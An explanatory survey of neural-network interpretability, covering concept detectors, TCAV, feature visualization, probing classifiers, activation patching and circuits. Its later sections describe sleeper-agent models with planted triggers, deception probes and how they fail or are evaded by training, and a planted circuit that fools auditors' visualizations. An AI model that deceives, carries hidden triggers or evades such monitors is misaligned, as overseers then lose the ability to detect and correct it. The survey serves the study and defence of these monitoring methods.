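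$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

A unit counts as a detector if this ratio, *intersection over union*, exceeds 0.04. That threshold is lenient, since two regions of 100 pixels each pass if they share 8 pixels (8/192 is slightly more than 0.04). But the procedure also keeps scores low. Even a unit that responded only to sky would score poorly, because its marked region covers 0.5% of positions and sky covers far more.

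Bau and colleagues asked human raters to check the automatic labels on an AlexNet trained to recognise places. In its last convolutional layer, 194 of the 256 units had a description that people agreed on. For those units, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels, compared with 91% of the labels written by people. In the first layer they accepted only 37% of the automatic labels, because the dataset had few labels for the simple patterns that units there respond to.

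Bau and colleagues also tested whether single units are special, since earlier work had found random mixtures of units just as interpretable. They applied a random rotation to the activations of those 256 units, so that each new "unit" was a mixture of all the old ones. The rotation loses no information and a later layer could undo it, but the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. In this network, concepts tended to line up with individual units. A plausible reason is that the non-linear function acts on each unit separately, which doesn't happen in a transformer's residual stream.

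*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) gives a less favorable assessment. Even the best examples that Bau and colleagues showed had an overlap ratio of at most 30%, and only about a quarter of the concepts matched any unit. Overlap also doesn't establish what a unit does. A unit may respond to lamps without affecting any decision about lamps, and testing whether it does would require removing it.

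### Directions for concepts that people choose

Network Dissection can find only the concepts in its dataset, and only in single units. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, removed both limits with *concept activation vectors*. The user defines a concept by collecting examples of it. To test whether stripes matter to a classifier's score for "zebra", one proceeds as follows:

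1. Collect pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures. Thirty pictures of a concept are sometimes enough.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations $f_l(x)$ at some layer $l$.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept direction $v$ is the vector of length 1 that is perpendicular to the boundary and points towards the striped side.
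4. For each zebra picture, compute how fast the zebra score $h$ changes as the activations move slightly along $v$:

$$S(x) = \nabla h\big(f_l(x)\big) \cdot v$$

5. Report the fraction of zebra pictures for which $S(x)$ is positive. Kim and colleagues call this the TCAV score, for "testing with concept activation vectors".

Suppose the layer has two units and $v = (0.6, 0.8)$. A zebra picture with gradient $(2, -1)$ gives $S = 1.2 - 0.8 = 0.4$ and counts towards the score, while one with gradient $(1, -1)$ gives $S = -0.2$ and does not. Because only the sign of $S$ matters, a concept with a tiny positive influence on every zebra picture gets the highest possible score.

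Any two sets of pictures, even random ones, yield a direction. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure with different random pictures, typically 500 times, and discard a concept unless its scores differ reliably from 0.5. For zebras, this test eliminated "dotted", which had scored high in one layer. Of the textures that passed, "striped" was consistently the most important. The method also linked "female" to the class "apron" and a particular race to "ping-pong ball", although nobody had trained the networks to recognise gender or race.

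Elman found a direction for grammatical number but could not confirm that the network used it. The derivative in step 4 partly addresses this problem by measuring whether the output responds to movement along a direction. But it describes only very small movements, and adding stripes to a real picture may also change the activations in other ways.

Kim and colleagues also tested the method in a case where they could work out the right answer. They wrote captions onto pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and trained four networks, each with a different share of wrong captions. They then measured how much each network relied on the image itself by testing its accuracy on pictures without captions. The TCAV scores closely tracked this accuracy for cabs and cucumbers. Fifty people tried to judge the networks' reliance on the image from saliency maps (integrated gradients and SmoothGrad). They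 were right 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

Concept activation vectors were an early attempt to look inside a network for concepts that people had chosen in advance. Their weakness is that the examples used to define a concept always contain more than the concept. When Kim and colleagues fitted a direction to photographs of CEOs and used it to rank pictures of stripes, the top three were pinstripes, so the direction had probably captured business clothing. Clean examples of something like deception are even harder to collect, because it has no typical appearance.

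### Testing the pictures on people

For about a decade, researchers judged synthetic images mainly by how they looked. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) instead measured whether the images helped people predict a unit's behaviour. Participants saw images that activated a feature map in Inception very strongly or very weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more. They were right 82% of the time with synthetic images, 92% with photographs, and close to chance without example images. With only one example image, the figures were 65% for synthetic images and 73% for photographs. Experts did no better than lay people.

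The task favors photographs somewhat, because participants had to make predictions about photographs. One could also still argue that synthetic images are better at isolating causes. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested that argument directly in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a square patch covered. They placed one patch where it reduced the activation most and the other where it reduced it least. Participants had to pick the copy that activated the unit more.

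| Reference images | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Synthetic | 68% |
| Photographs, partly blurred photographs, or a mixture of photographs and synthetic images | 66–67% |
| None | 60% |

So synthetic images helped a little, but no more than photographs did, even on the task meant to suit them.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, found that larger and newer image models were no easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, the first version of Inception. They ran the simpler prediction task on 767 units from nine models and collected over 130,000 responses. Bau and colleagues had ranked GoogLeNet below the deeper ResNet, but they counted distinct labelled concepts rather than measuring how well people could predict a unit's responses.

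In the standard task, the two test photographs are the most and least activating ones in the dataset. For two models, the researchers instead chose photographs with slightly less extreme activations, around the 99th percentile. Accuracy dropped sharply when the examples were photographs, and nearly to chance when they were synthetic images. People had learned what a unit does at its extreme but not much about what it does at other activation levels.

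### Fake pictures and the limits of a maximum

A company could also fake the images to mislead an auditor. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built a small circuit into Inception, including a classifier that tells photographs from synthetic images with 99.49% accuracy. The altered feather unit still responds to feathers in photographs, but when the input is synthetic it passes on the activation of a doughnut unit, so anyone who visualises the feather unit sees a doughnut. When Geirhos and colleagues altered every unit in the last layer this way, the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

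Few networks contain a planted circuit, so they also examined an ordinary one. If a synthetic image of a cat explains how the network processes cats, it should activate roughly the same units as photographs of cats. In the first two-thirds of the layers, the synthetic image's activations were only about as similar to those for cat photographs as the activations for photographs of unrelated things were. The similarity rose only in the last third. This result is more worrying than the fake pictures because nobody had tampered with the network.

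Better regularisers can't fully solve the problem, because even a perfect search finds only the inputs where a function is largest or smallest. On the interval from 0 to 1, the functions $f(x) = x$ and $g(x) = x^{10}$ both have a minimum of 0 at $x = 0$ and a maximum of 1 at $x = 1$, but at $x = 0.8$, $f$ is 0.8 and $g$ is about 0.11. Geirhos and colleagues proved that if one knows nothing else about a unit, no method of predicting its response from its extremes is guaranteed to do better than guessing the midpoint between them. Like the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues about attribution, this result concerns the worst case, and trained units may be easier to predict. Geirhos and colleagues advise using synthetic images to form hypotheses but not to confirm them, and always together with photographs.

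### A neuron for cats and cars

The varied images of Olah and colleagues also revealed a difficulty in the network itself, which is that a single neuron can respond to unrelated things. One unit in a middle layer of Inception responded to cat faces, foxes and the bodies of cars. Such units are called polysemantic neurons, and the one for cat faces and car fronts became the best-known example. Earlier methods tended to hide them. Erhan and colleagues kept only the strongest of their nine images, and Network Dissection kept only the best-matching label, so either method could have recorded this unit simply as a cat detector.

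Polysemantic neurons made it look hopeless to understand a network one neuron at a time. When the cat-and-car neuron is active, one has to check other neurons to know which of the two is in the picture, and those may be ambiguous too. If a later neuron has ten inputs with two meanings each, there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ ways to read them. If the pairings are arbitrary, working out one neuron doesn't help with the next. Polysemantic neurons also seemed common. Nick Cammarata, who studied these networks with Olah, recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that almost no neurons in Inception's last layer were easy to interpret. A 2023 project that he started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of a language model's neurons interpretable by its most lenient measure.

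Olah and colleagues concluded in 2017 that neurons are "not necessarily the right semantic units", but had almost no idea how to choose better directions. Concept activation vectors provide directions only for concepts that someone has already thought of. Superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have neurons by letting the features' directions overlap, became the leading explanation for polysemantic neurons. Because of it, much of the field set out to separate the features before studying anything else. Cammarata now argues that researchers misread the original evidence and that most neurons are readable.

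## Probing classifiers, from linguistics to monitors of deployed models

To find a direction for "striped", Kim and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate the activations for striped pictures from those for random ones. Many researchers have trained classifiers like this and reported only their accuracy. A small classifier used in this way is called a *probe*. High accuracy shows that the property is *decodable*, meaning that the inputs that have it can be identified from the activations alone.

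To test whether a language model's activations contain each word's part of speech, one proceeds as follows:

1. Run sentences through the trained model and record the activation vector $h$ for every word at some layer.
2. Label each vector "noun", "verb" and so on, usually from text that linguists have annotated.
3. Train a classifier to predict the labels from the vectors, leaving the model's own weights alone.
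4. Measure its accuracy on sentences held out from training.

A linear probe computes

$$\hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}(W h + b)$$

where $W$ has a row of weights for each label, $b$ has an offset for each label, and the softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities that add up to 1. With only two labels, this reduces to a single direction $w$, and the probe chooses a label by the sign of $w \cdot h + b$.

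### From word vectors to thermometers

Köhn (2015), in *What's in an Embedding?*, trained linear classifiers on word embeddings, which are fixed vectors that each stand for one word. The classifiers predicted properties such as part of speech, case, gender and tense in seven languages. As a baseline, Köhn always guessed the most common class. The upper limit was the accuracy of choosing the most common class for each word, because a classifier can't distinguish uses of a word that share one embedding, such as "put" in the past and present tense. The better embeddings came close to this limit on every task.

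In 2016 researchers began to probe the vectors that networks compute for whole sentences. *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks* (Adi, Kermany and colleagues, 2016) pointed out that earlier analyses of hidden units depended on the particular model, while a prediction task works on any vector. That generality probably helped probes to spread. Shi and colleagues also probed language networks that year, according to *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024).

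Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, put probes at many layers of image classifiers and compared the probes to thermometers, which take readings without affecting what they measure. Each probe sorted images into the same set of classes as the network. In ResNet-50, a probe on the raw pixels was wrong 99% of the time. The error fell to 94% after the first block of layers, 77% after the eighth and 31% after the sixteenth, with only one tiny increase between blocks.

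A linear probe measures how accessible information is to a linear classifier, and this accessibility can improve from layer to layer even as the total amount of information shrinks. Each layer computes its activations from the layer below, so it can't contain more information about the image than that layer does. Alain and Bengio illustrated the difference between information and accessibility with a photograph of a lion and the same file printed as hexadecimal digits. The digits contain all the information in the picture, but nobody could quickly spot the lion in them.

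They also probed a small digit-recognition network before any training. Its random layers cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%. So a probe can do well on a network that has learned nothing, and critics took up this problem a few years later.

### A grammatical tree inside BERT

Probing became very popular among language researchers with the arrival of ELMo and BERT, two language models from 2018 that give a word a different vector in each sentence. BlackBoxNLP, the first workshop on analysing such networks, took place that year. Saphra and Wiegreffe recount that it immediately became one of the most popular workshops at the field's main conferences. *What do you learn from context?* (Tenney, Xia and colleagues, 2019) probed four models with a suite of tasks from traditional language processing. Many studies found that lower layers encode the more local properties of the text.

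Most of these probes predicted a label for one word or phrase. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for the grammar of an entire sentence. Linguists draw a sentence's grammar as a tree that links each word to the word it depends on. In the tree for "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", "was" is one link from "chef" but four from "store", the word right before it. This matters for predicting text because the chef is the one who is out of food.

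The *structural probe* is a matrix $B$ that transforms the word vectors so that squared distances between them match the number of links $d(i,j)$ between words:

$$\min_B \sum_{s} \frac{1}{|s|^2} \sum_{i,j} \Big|\, d(i,j) - \|B(h_i - h_j)\|^2 \Big|$$

Here $s$ runs over the training sentences and $|s|$ is the number of words in each. For a new sentence, one computes the distance between every pair of words and joins the words into the tree with the smallest total distance.

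For example, $B$ could place "was" at $(0, 0)$, "chef" at $(1, 0)$ and "store" at $(1, 1.73)$. The squared distances are then 1 from "was" to "chef", 3 from "chef" to "store" and 4 from "was" to "store", which match the number of links between the words in the tree. Plain distances would not work for every tree. If three words depend on a fourth, each pair of them is two links apart, but three points at distance 1 from a common centre can't all be at distance 2 from one another. Squared distances can represent this tree if each link has its own direction, perpendicular to the others.

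The probe recovered 79.8% of the links in a standard test set from the smaller version of BERT and 82.5% from the larger one, according to Oliver's Notes, a personal website. The middle layers gave the best results. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, Hewitt's own account of the work, reports that the same procedure fails on ELMo's lowest layer, whose vectors ignore the rest of the sentence. This is good evidence that the probe did not invent the trees by itself. But the trees had errors no parser would make, such as attaching "the" to a verb, and Hewitt was cautious about the conclusion. A probe shows that a model encodes a property in a way that particular probe can extract, which doesn't establish that the model has learned grammar.

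### Decodable but unused

The main difficulty is that a probe can find information in a hidden layer that the network's output discards, as in the edge network described earlier. A probe with $w = (1, -1)$ on that network's two hidden units computes $h_1 - h_2 = x_1 - x_2$, so the sign of the result identifies the brighter pixel with perfect accuracy. But the network's output, $h_1 + h_2$, doesn't depend on which pixel is brighter, because swapping the two pixels leaves it unchanged.

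Ravichander and colleagues found in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) that models encode linguistic properties even when their task does not require them.

There is also a more basic worry, which is that the probe may do the work itself. If activations preserve everything about the input, a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn *any* task from them. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. For part of speech, they gave every word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. "Dog" might always count as a preposition. No linguistic knowledge helps with such a *control task*, so a probe can only do well by recognising words and memorising their tags. They then defined

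$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

The results for ELMo's first layer above the word embeddings show why accuracy alone is a poor guide:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

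All three probes are equally good at the real task, but the large one can learn random tags almost as well. Dropout, the most common method of restraining probes, didn't reliably help. Accuracy and selectivity also ranked ELMo's layers differently. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's higher accuracy may only mean that the word is easier to identify from that layer.

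A probe can score well on a control task partly because activations that encode word identity well can make even random labels easy to read, so the score doesn't depend on the probe alone. This problem arose in *Probing via Prompting* (2022), which turned probing into a prompting task. Its method scored 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective in the comparison, although another test had suggested the opposite. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) proposed a different measure, the number of bits needed to communicate the labels to someone who already has the activations. This measure reflects both a probe's accuracy and the effort needed to achieve it.

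Researchers still use control tasks, adapted to new questions. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning lead to success when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. The control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. Probes are scored by *AUROC*, the probability that a probe ranks a random successful state above a random unsuccessful one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. All 50 probes at the main layers scored higher than the control, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another.

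### Removing what the probe found

Control tasks address the worry about the probe, but they don't show whether the network uses the property. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested that by deleting the property and checking whether the network got worse at its job. For a probe with direction $w$, the deletion is

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\|w\|^2}\, w$$

In the edge network at the input (0.9, 0.2), $h = (0.7, 0)$ and $w = (1, -1)$, so $\tilde{h} = (0.35, 0.35)$. The probe now reads zero, but the network's output is still 0.7. The test correctly shows that the output does not depend on which pixel is brighter.

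In a large model, a property can usually still be decoded after one deletion. Elazar and colleagues therefore trained a new probe on what was left, deleted its directions too, and repeated this until no linear probe did appreciably better than guessing the most common label. They applied the method to BERT's last hidden layer and measured how often the model still predicted the right word. Because any deletion can do damage, they compared the results with those from deleting the same number of random directions. Without any deletion, accuracy was about 94%.

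| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction afterwards | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

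Phrase boundaries are the clearest cases of information that is present but unused, since probes decoded them well and deleting them did no harm. Part of speech clearly mattered. The result for grammatical role is much less convincing, because deleting it meant removing 738 of this BERT model's 768 dimensions, and removing any 738 would ruin the model.

Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between a property's probe accuracy and its importance. They tested six properties, too few to rule one out, but the result for phrase boundaries is enough to show that one can't infer from a probe's accuracy that the model uses a property. In the runs above, BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the researchers hid that word, as in most of BERT's training, phrase boundaries had some effect. Deleting phrase ends lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while deleting random directions lowered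 it to 57.3%.

Deletion tests can wrongly suggest that a network uses a property, because removing that property may also remove others that correlate with it. They can also wrongly suggest that the network ignores a property, since, as Barez and colleagues note, the network may keep a second copy elsewhere. *Refit the Probe* (2026) objects specifically to treating the removal of one direction as a test of whether the network needs the property.

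### Are attention weights an explanation?

A similar argument arose over attention. An attention module computes explicit weights for how much information it takes from each token, and many people displayed these weights as explanations of a model's output. In 2019 Jain and Wallace argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that this was a mistake, because they found that the weights agreed only weakly with other measures of a word's importance and that very different weights could often produce nearly the same prediction.

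Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year, in *Attention is not not Explanation*, that Jain and Wallace had built these alternative weights separately for each input, without showing that a trained model would produce them. They also argued that an explanation can be useful without being the only possible one. Both sides were partly right, and their debate raised the standard of evidence. Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that researchers still present attention patterns but now more often check them with causal experiments.

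### Probes for truth and deception

Barez and colleagues date the heyday of probing to 2016–2019. It returned in 2022, largely among researchers interested in AI safety, who wanted to detect whether a statement is true or whether a model is deceiving someone.

Burns and colleagues looked for truth without using any labels. They turned each question into two statements, one answering yes and one answering no, and trained a probe to assign them probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ that minimise

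$$\big(p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term makes the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second stops the probe from giving 0.5 for everything. But a probe could satisfy the formula just as well by tracking another property that exactly one of the two statements has, such as being what the narrator of the text believes. Marks and Tegmark later used labelled true and false statements, and intervened on the directions they found to check that these affected the model's behaviour.

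In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues built a detector for "sleeper agents", models that researchers had trained to behave normally until a trigger appeared, such as a prompt indicating that the year was 2024. They took the average activation for prompts in which the model answers yes to a question like "Are you doing something dangerous?" and subtracted the average for prompts in which it answers no (as described by Barez and colleagues). Projecting new activations onto this direction identified triggered behaviour with an AUROC above 0.99, although they had used no examples of the trigger or the bad behaviour to make it.

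That result is impressive, but we may learn little from it about the concept of danger. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggested that triggered and untriggered activations were so far apart that many directions would separate them. The activations of a model that became deceptive without a planted trigger might not be so clearly separated.

In 2025 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained probes on contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive, then tested them on strategic deception that wasn't in the training data. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999.

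### Why a weak explanation can be a good detector

The objections of 2019 and 2020 don't rule out these results. A thermometer detects a fever without measuring the cause of the illness. Likewise, a probe can flag deception by reading activations that play no part in producing it, as long as they reliably accompany it. Barez and colleagues make this argument about the sleeper agents, saying that a safety filter doesn't have to explain the behavior it detects.

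Detectors are also easier to evaluate than explanations, because researchers can count a detector's errors on labelled examples of honest and deceptive answers but have no list of correct explanations to compare with. This suited researchers who had become impatient with more elaborate methods. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that their team at Google DeepMind had given up on fully reverse-engineering networks. They advised others to spend a few days on prompting, steering and probes before trying anything complicated, partly because probes built on sparse autoencoders had mostly failed to generalise better than simpler ones. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimated that 30 to 60 full-time researchers were working this way.

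Probes also add very little computation, since the model computes its activations anyway. A model with 8 billion parameters does roughly 8 billion multiplications per token. If its activation vectors have 4,096 entries, a linear probe adds 4,096 more. A company could therefore check every token of every conversation, which would be expensive with a second language model as the monitor. By 2026, monitoring with probes had become an engineering topic, as in the paper *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini*, which is about Google's family of commercial models.

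A high AUROC doesn't by itself make a probe a usable monitor, though. Suppose one response in 10,000 is deceptive, and a probe catches 95% of those while flagging 1% of honest responses. Among a million responses, it would catch 95 of the 100 deceptive ones and raise about 10,000 false alarms. The probe could still be useful if its alarms only trigger a slower, more careful check.

### When the probe reads backwards

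The thermometer comparison assumes that the correlation holds in new cases, and for deception it often hasn't. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that deception probes can fail even in simple scenarios, picking up spurious correlations and flagging responses that were not deceptive. The choice of instructions used to create the training examples explained 70.6% of the variation in performance. A single improved probe for all kinds of deception raised the AUROC by only 0.032, while picking the best probe for each kind after the fact raised it by 0.108. They therefore recommend that organisations decide which kinds of deception worry them and build a probe for each, which is sensible but offers little protection against a kind nobody has anticipated.

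Probes sometimes do much worse than guessing. An AUROC well below 0.5 means that a probe tends to rank deceptive answers as *more* honest than honest ones. *The Truth Was Never Gone* cites an AUROC of 0.374 for one case of prompted deception. It also cites an average of 0.376 across four models outside the probes' original domain, after reinforcement learning that had never targeted the probes, though results varied widely between those models.

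A probe can get this backwards because of its training data. If all the examples come from a model that is answering honestly, the true answer is always the same as the answer the model is about to give, so the probe can't learn which one to track. When the model lies, the two answers differ, and a probe that tracks the model's answer will be wrong every time. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, truth probes trained only on honest examples scored near zero at the final layer. Probes trained on a mixture of honest and deceptive examples scored 1.000 there, including on a model that had learned to answer falsely because it was rewarded for it.

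So the activations still contained the information, but the first probes read it in reverse. The remedy is harder to apply outside an experiment because it requires examples in which the model is already known to be deceptive. Elazar and colleagues' objection also matters in practice here, because a probe that tracks something the model merely happens to encode gives no warning when further training changes what that information correlates with.

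Models may also learn to evade probes if training rewards them for it. Gupta and Jenner (2025) found that monitors that judge each token separately became highly vulnerable to this, while probes that take the highest score over a whole response, or learn which tokens to weigh most, remained robust. In late 2026, researchers were still working on how to make probes generalize to new kinds of deception, as the title of *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) indicates ("OOD" means "out of distribution", or unlike the training data).

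Probing largely meets the definition of a revival, although much of the revival happened in a different research community. Language researchers never stopped using probes, and their criticisms of them still apply. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that the newer work on linear directions lacked causal evidence, as earlier probing had. They add that the newer work's remedy was to intervene on the activations, which language researchers had already tried in 2018.

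## Causal interventions and circuits

Deleting the information a probe has found, as Elazar and colleagues did, may also remove other information. In *activation patching*, a more precise test, researchers replace an activation with its value on a different input and check whether the output changes as expected. Most attempts to find circuits in language models rely on this method.

### One patch in numbers

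Suppose a language model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome" and "The Louvre is in" with "Paris". Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use this pair to look for the parts of a model that handle the landmark. The score that the model gives each possible next token, before the softmax, is called a *logit*. Let $D$ be the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris". With invented numbers, the experiment goes as follows:

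1. Run the Colosseum prompt (the "clean" run) and save the activations. The logits are 16 for "Rome" and 11 for "Paris", so $D = 5$.
2. Run the Louvre prompt (the "corrupted" run). The logits are 10 and 13, so $D = -3$.
3. Run the Louvre prompt again, but overwrite one activation, such as the output of the eighth MLP at the word "in", with the value saved in step 1. The logits are now 13 and 12, so $D = 1$.
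4. Express the change as a share of the gap between the two ordinary runs:

$$\frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}}{D_{\text{clean}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}} = \frac{1 - (-3)}{5 - (-3)} = 0.5$$

The result is 0 if the patch changes nothing and 1 if it fully restores the clean behaviour. Researchers usually repeat the experiment for many layers and token positions.

Patching finds only the parts that respond to the difference between the two prompts. Both prompts are English sentences about a location, so parts that handle English in general won't show up. One would find those by pairing the Colosseum prompt with its Italian translation.

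Researchers can also paste activations from the Louvre run into the Colosseum run, and the results may be quite different. If either of two components is enough to produce "Rome", restoring one of them in the Louvre run brings the answer back, but corrupting one in the Colosseum run doesn't change the answer. If the model needs both, corrupting either one breaks the answer, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back.

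The result also depends on the measure. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer logit differences to probabilities, because adding 2 to a token's logit can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on its starting probability. But a patch that simply damages the model can also improve $D$ by lowering the logit of "Paris", so it helps to check both logits. In the example, most of the change came from the logit of "Rome".

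### Causal mediation and causal abstraction

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, took this kind of experiment from the statistics of cause and effect. A drug may give patients headaches that lead them to take aspirin, which also affects their health. *Causal mediation analysis* separates the drug's direct effect from its indirect effect through the aspirin. Vig and colleagues put parts of a language model in the aspirin's place, either single neurons or *attention heads*, the parallel units that make up an attention module.

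"Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis" (2020) studied gender bias mainly in GPT-2, a family of language models that OpenAI released in 2019. In its example, the model continues "The nurse said that" with "he" 3.1% of the time and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio is 13.1. To measure the indirect effect through one neuron, the paper keeps "nurse" in the prompt but patches the neuron, setting it to the value it has when "man" replaces "nurse".

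"Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis" tested attention heads on sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people, replacing "she" with "he". In the smallest standard version of GPT-2, patching 10 of the 144 heads had as much effect as patching all of them. The effect was not concentrated in this way in a network with random weights, so the concentration was a result of training.

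In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) started instead from a guess about the algorithm. For example, someone might guess that a network that adds three numbers first computes $x + y$ at some location $L$ and then adds $z$. They can test this by running the network on (1, 2, 3) but replacing the activation at $L$ with the one from (4, 5, 6). If the guess is right, the output will be $4 + 5 + 3 = 12$. If such predictions hold for every pair of inputs, and a similar test succeeds for $z$, the algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network.

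This is more demanding than testing whether a component matters, because the hypothesis has to predict the exact output. Geiger and colleagues applied it to networks trained to judge whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another, using sentences full of words like "every", "some" and "not". A BERT model got 88% right and partly matched a step-by-step logical algorithm, while a recurrent network got 46% right and showed no such structure.

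### Circuits in image models

The word "circuit" came from a group that worked on image classifiers and had little contact with these language researchers. In *Zoom In* (March 2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues claimed that networks contain meaningful features, that the weights between features form circuits people can understand, and that similar features and circuits appear in different networks. Their examples of features included detectors for curves and for dog heads in any pose.

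Their main evidence for circuits was the weights, much as Hinton had studied the weights connecting 24 inputs, one per person, to six units. The third claim, *universality*, affects how much work the whole programme requires. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, argue that without it the effort to understand language models would be practically doomed, since every network could solve the same task in its own way.

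In language models, researchers mostly came to define a circuit by its components, such as attention heads, and to find it by patching. "Finding a circuit" can therefore mean two rather different operations.

### Induction heads

The induction head is a circuit small enough to follow completely. An attention head decides which earlier tokens to read from and what to copy from them. Leaving out a scaling factor, its output at position $i$ is

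$$\mathrm{out}_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, h_j, \qquad A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\big(h_i^\top W_{QK}\, h_j\big)$$

where $h_j$ is the residual stream at token $j$. The matrix $W_{QK}$ determines where the head "attends", meaning which tokens get a large weight $A_{ij}$, and $W_{OV}$ determines what it copies from them.

Sawant and Krejčí give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later contains "Aunt" again. Two heads in different layers together predict "Sally":

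1. At "Sally", a *previous-token head* attends to the token before it and writes into the residual stream that this token was "Aunt".
2. At the second "Aunt", in a later layer, the *induction head* attends to positions whose previous token was "Aunt", and so to "Sally".
3. The induction head copies "Sally" forward, which raises its logit.

The mechanism does not depend on information about aunts or names, and it also works on repeated sequences of random tokens. Researchers use these sequences to identify such heads.

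*In-context learning* is a model's ability to use earlier parts of its prompt to predict later ones. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) presents evidence that induction heads cause much of this ability. These heads form during a short window in training, when the model's predictions also change abruptly. After that window, the model is worse at predicting what follows a repeated token if something different followed it last time, as one would expect if the heads copy what came next before.

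Two things happening at the same time is only weak evidence that one causes the other, so later work intervened on training. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) held chosen activations fixed throughout training and identified three smaller circuits that must form for an induction head to appear. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) proved that, for a minimal task and a modified transformer, training stays within a 19-dimensional subspace of the weights. In experiments, only three of these dimensions accounted for the induction head's emergence. The paper also showed that the time until the head emerges grows with the square of the context length.

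### How GPT-2 picks a name

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied a more complicated behaviour. The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should end with "Mary". The paper calls this task *indirect object identification*, because Mary is the indirect object. One can solve it by listing the names, removing any that occur twice and giving the one left. GPT-2 small, which has 117 million parameters, gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences, with an average difference of 3.56.

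To find the circuit, they worked backwards from the output with *path patching*, which changes what one head passes directly to a chosen later component and leaves its other connections alone. They first found the heads that directly affect the choice of name, then the heads that affect those, and so on. The result was 26 heads in seven groups:

| Heads | What they do in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous-token | Write "John" into the residual stream at the word after the first "John" |
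| Duplicate-token | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal that the name has occurred before |
| Induction | Send a similar signal by attending to the word after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition | At the final "to", use these signals to turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | Attend to names but lower their logits |
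| Backup name mover | Copy "Mary" if the name movers stop working |

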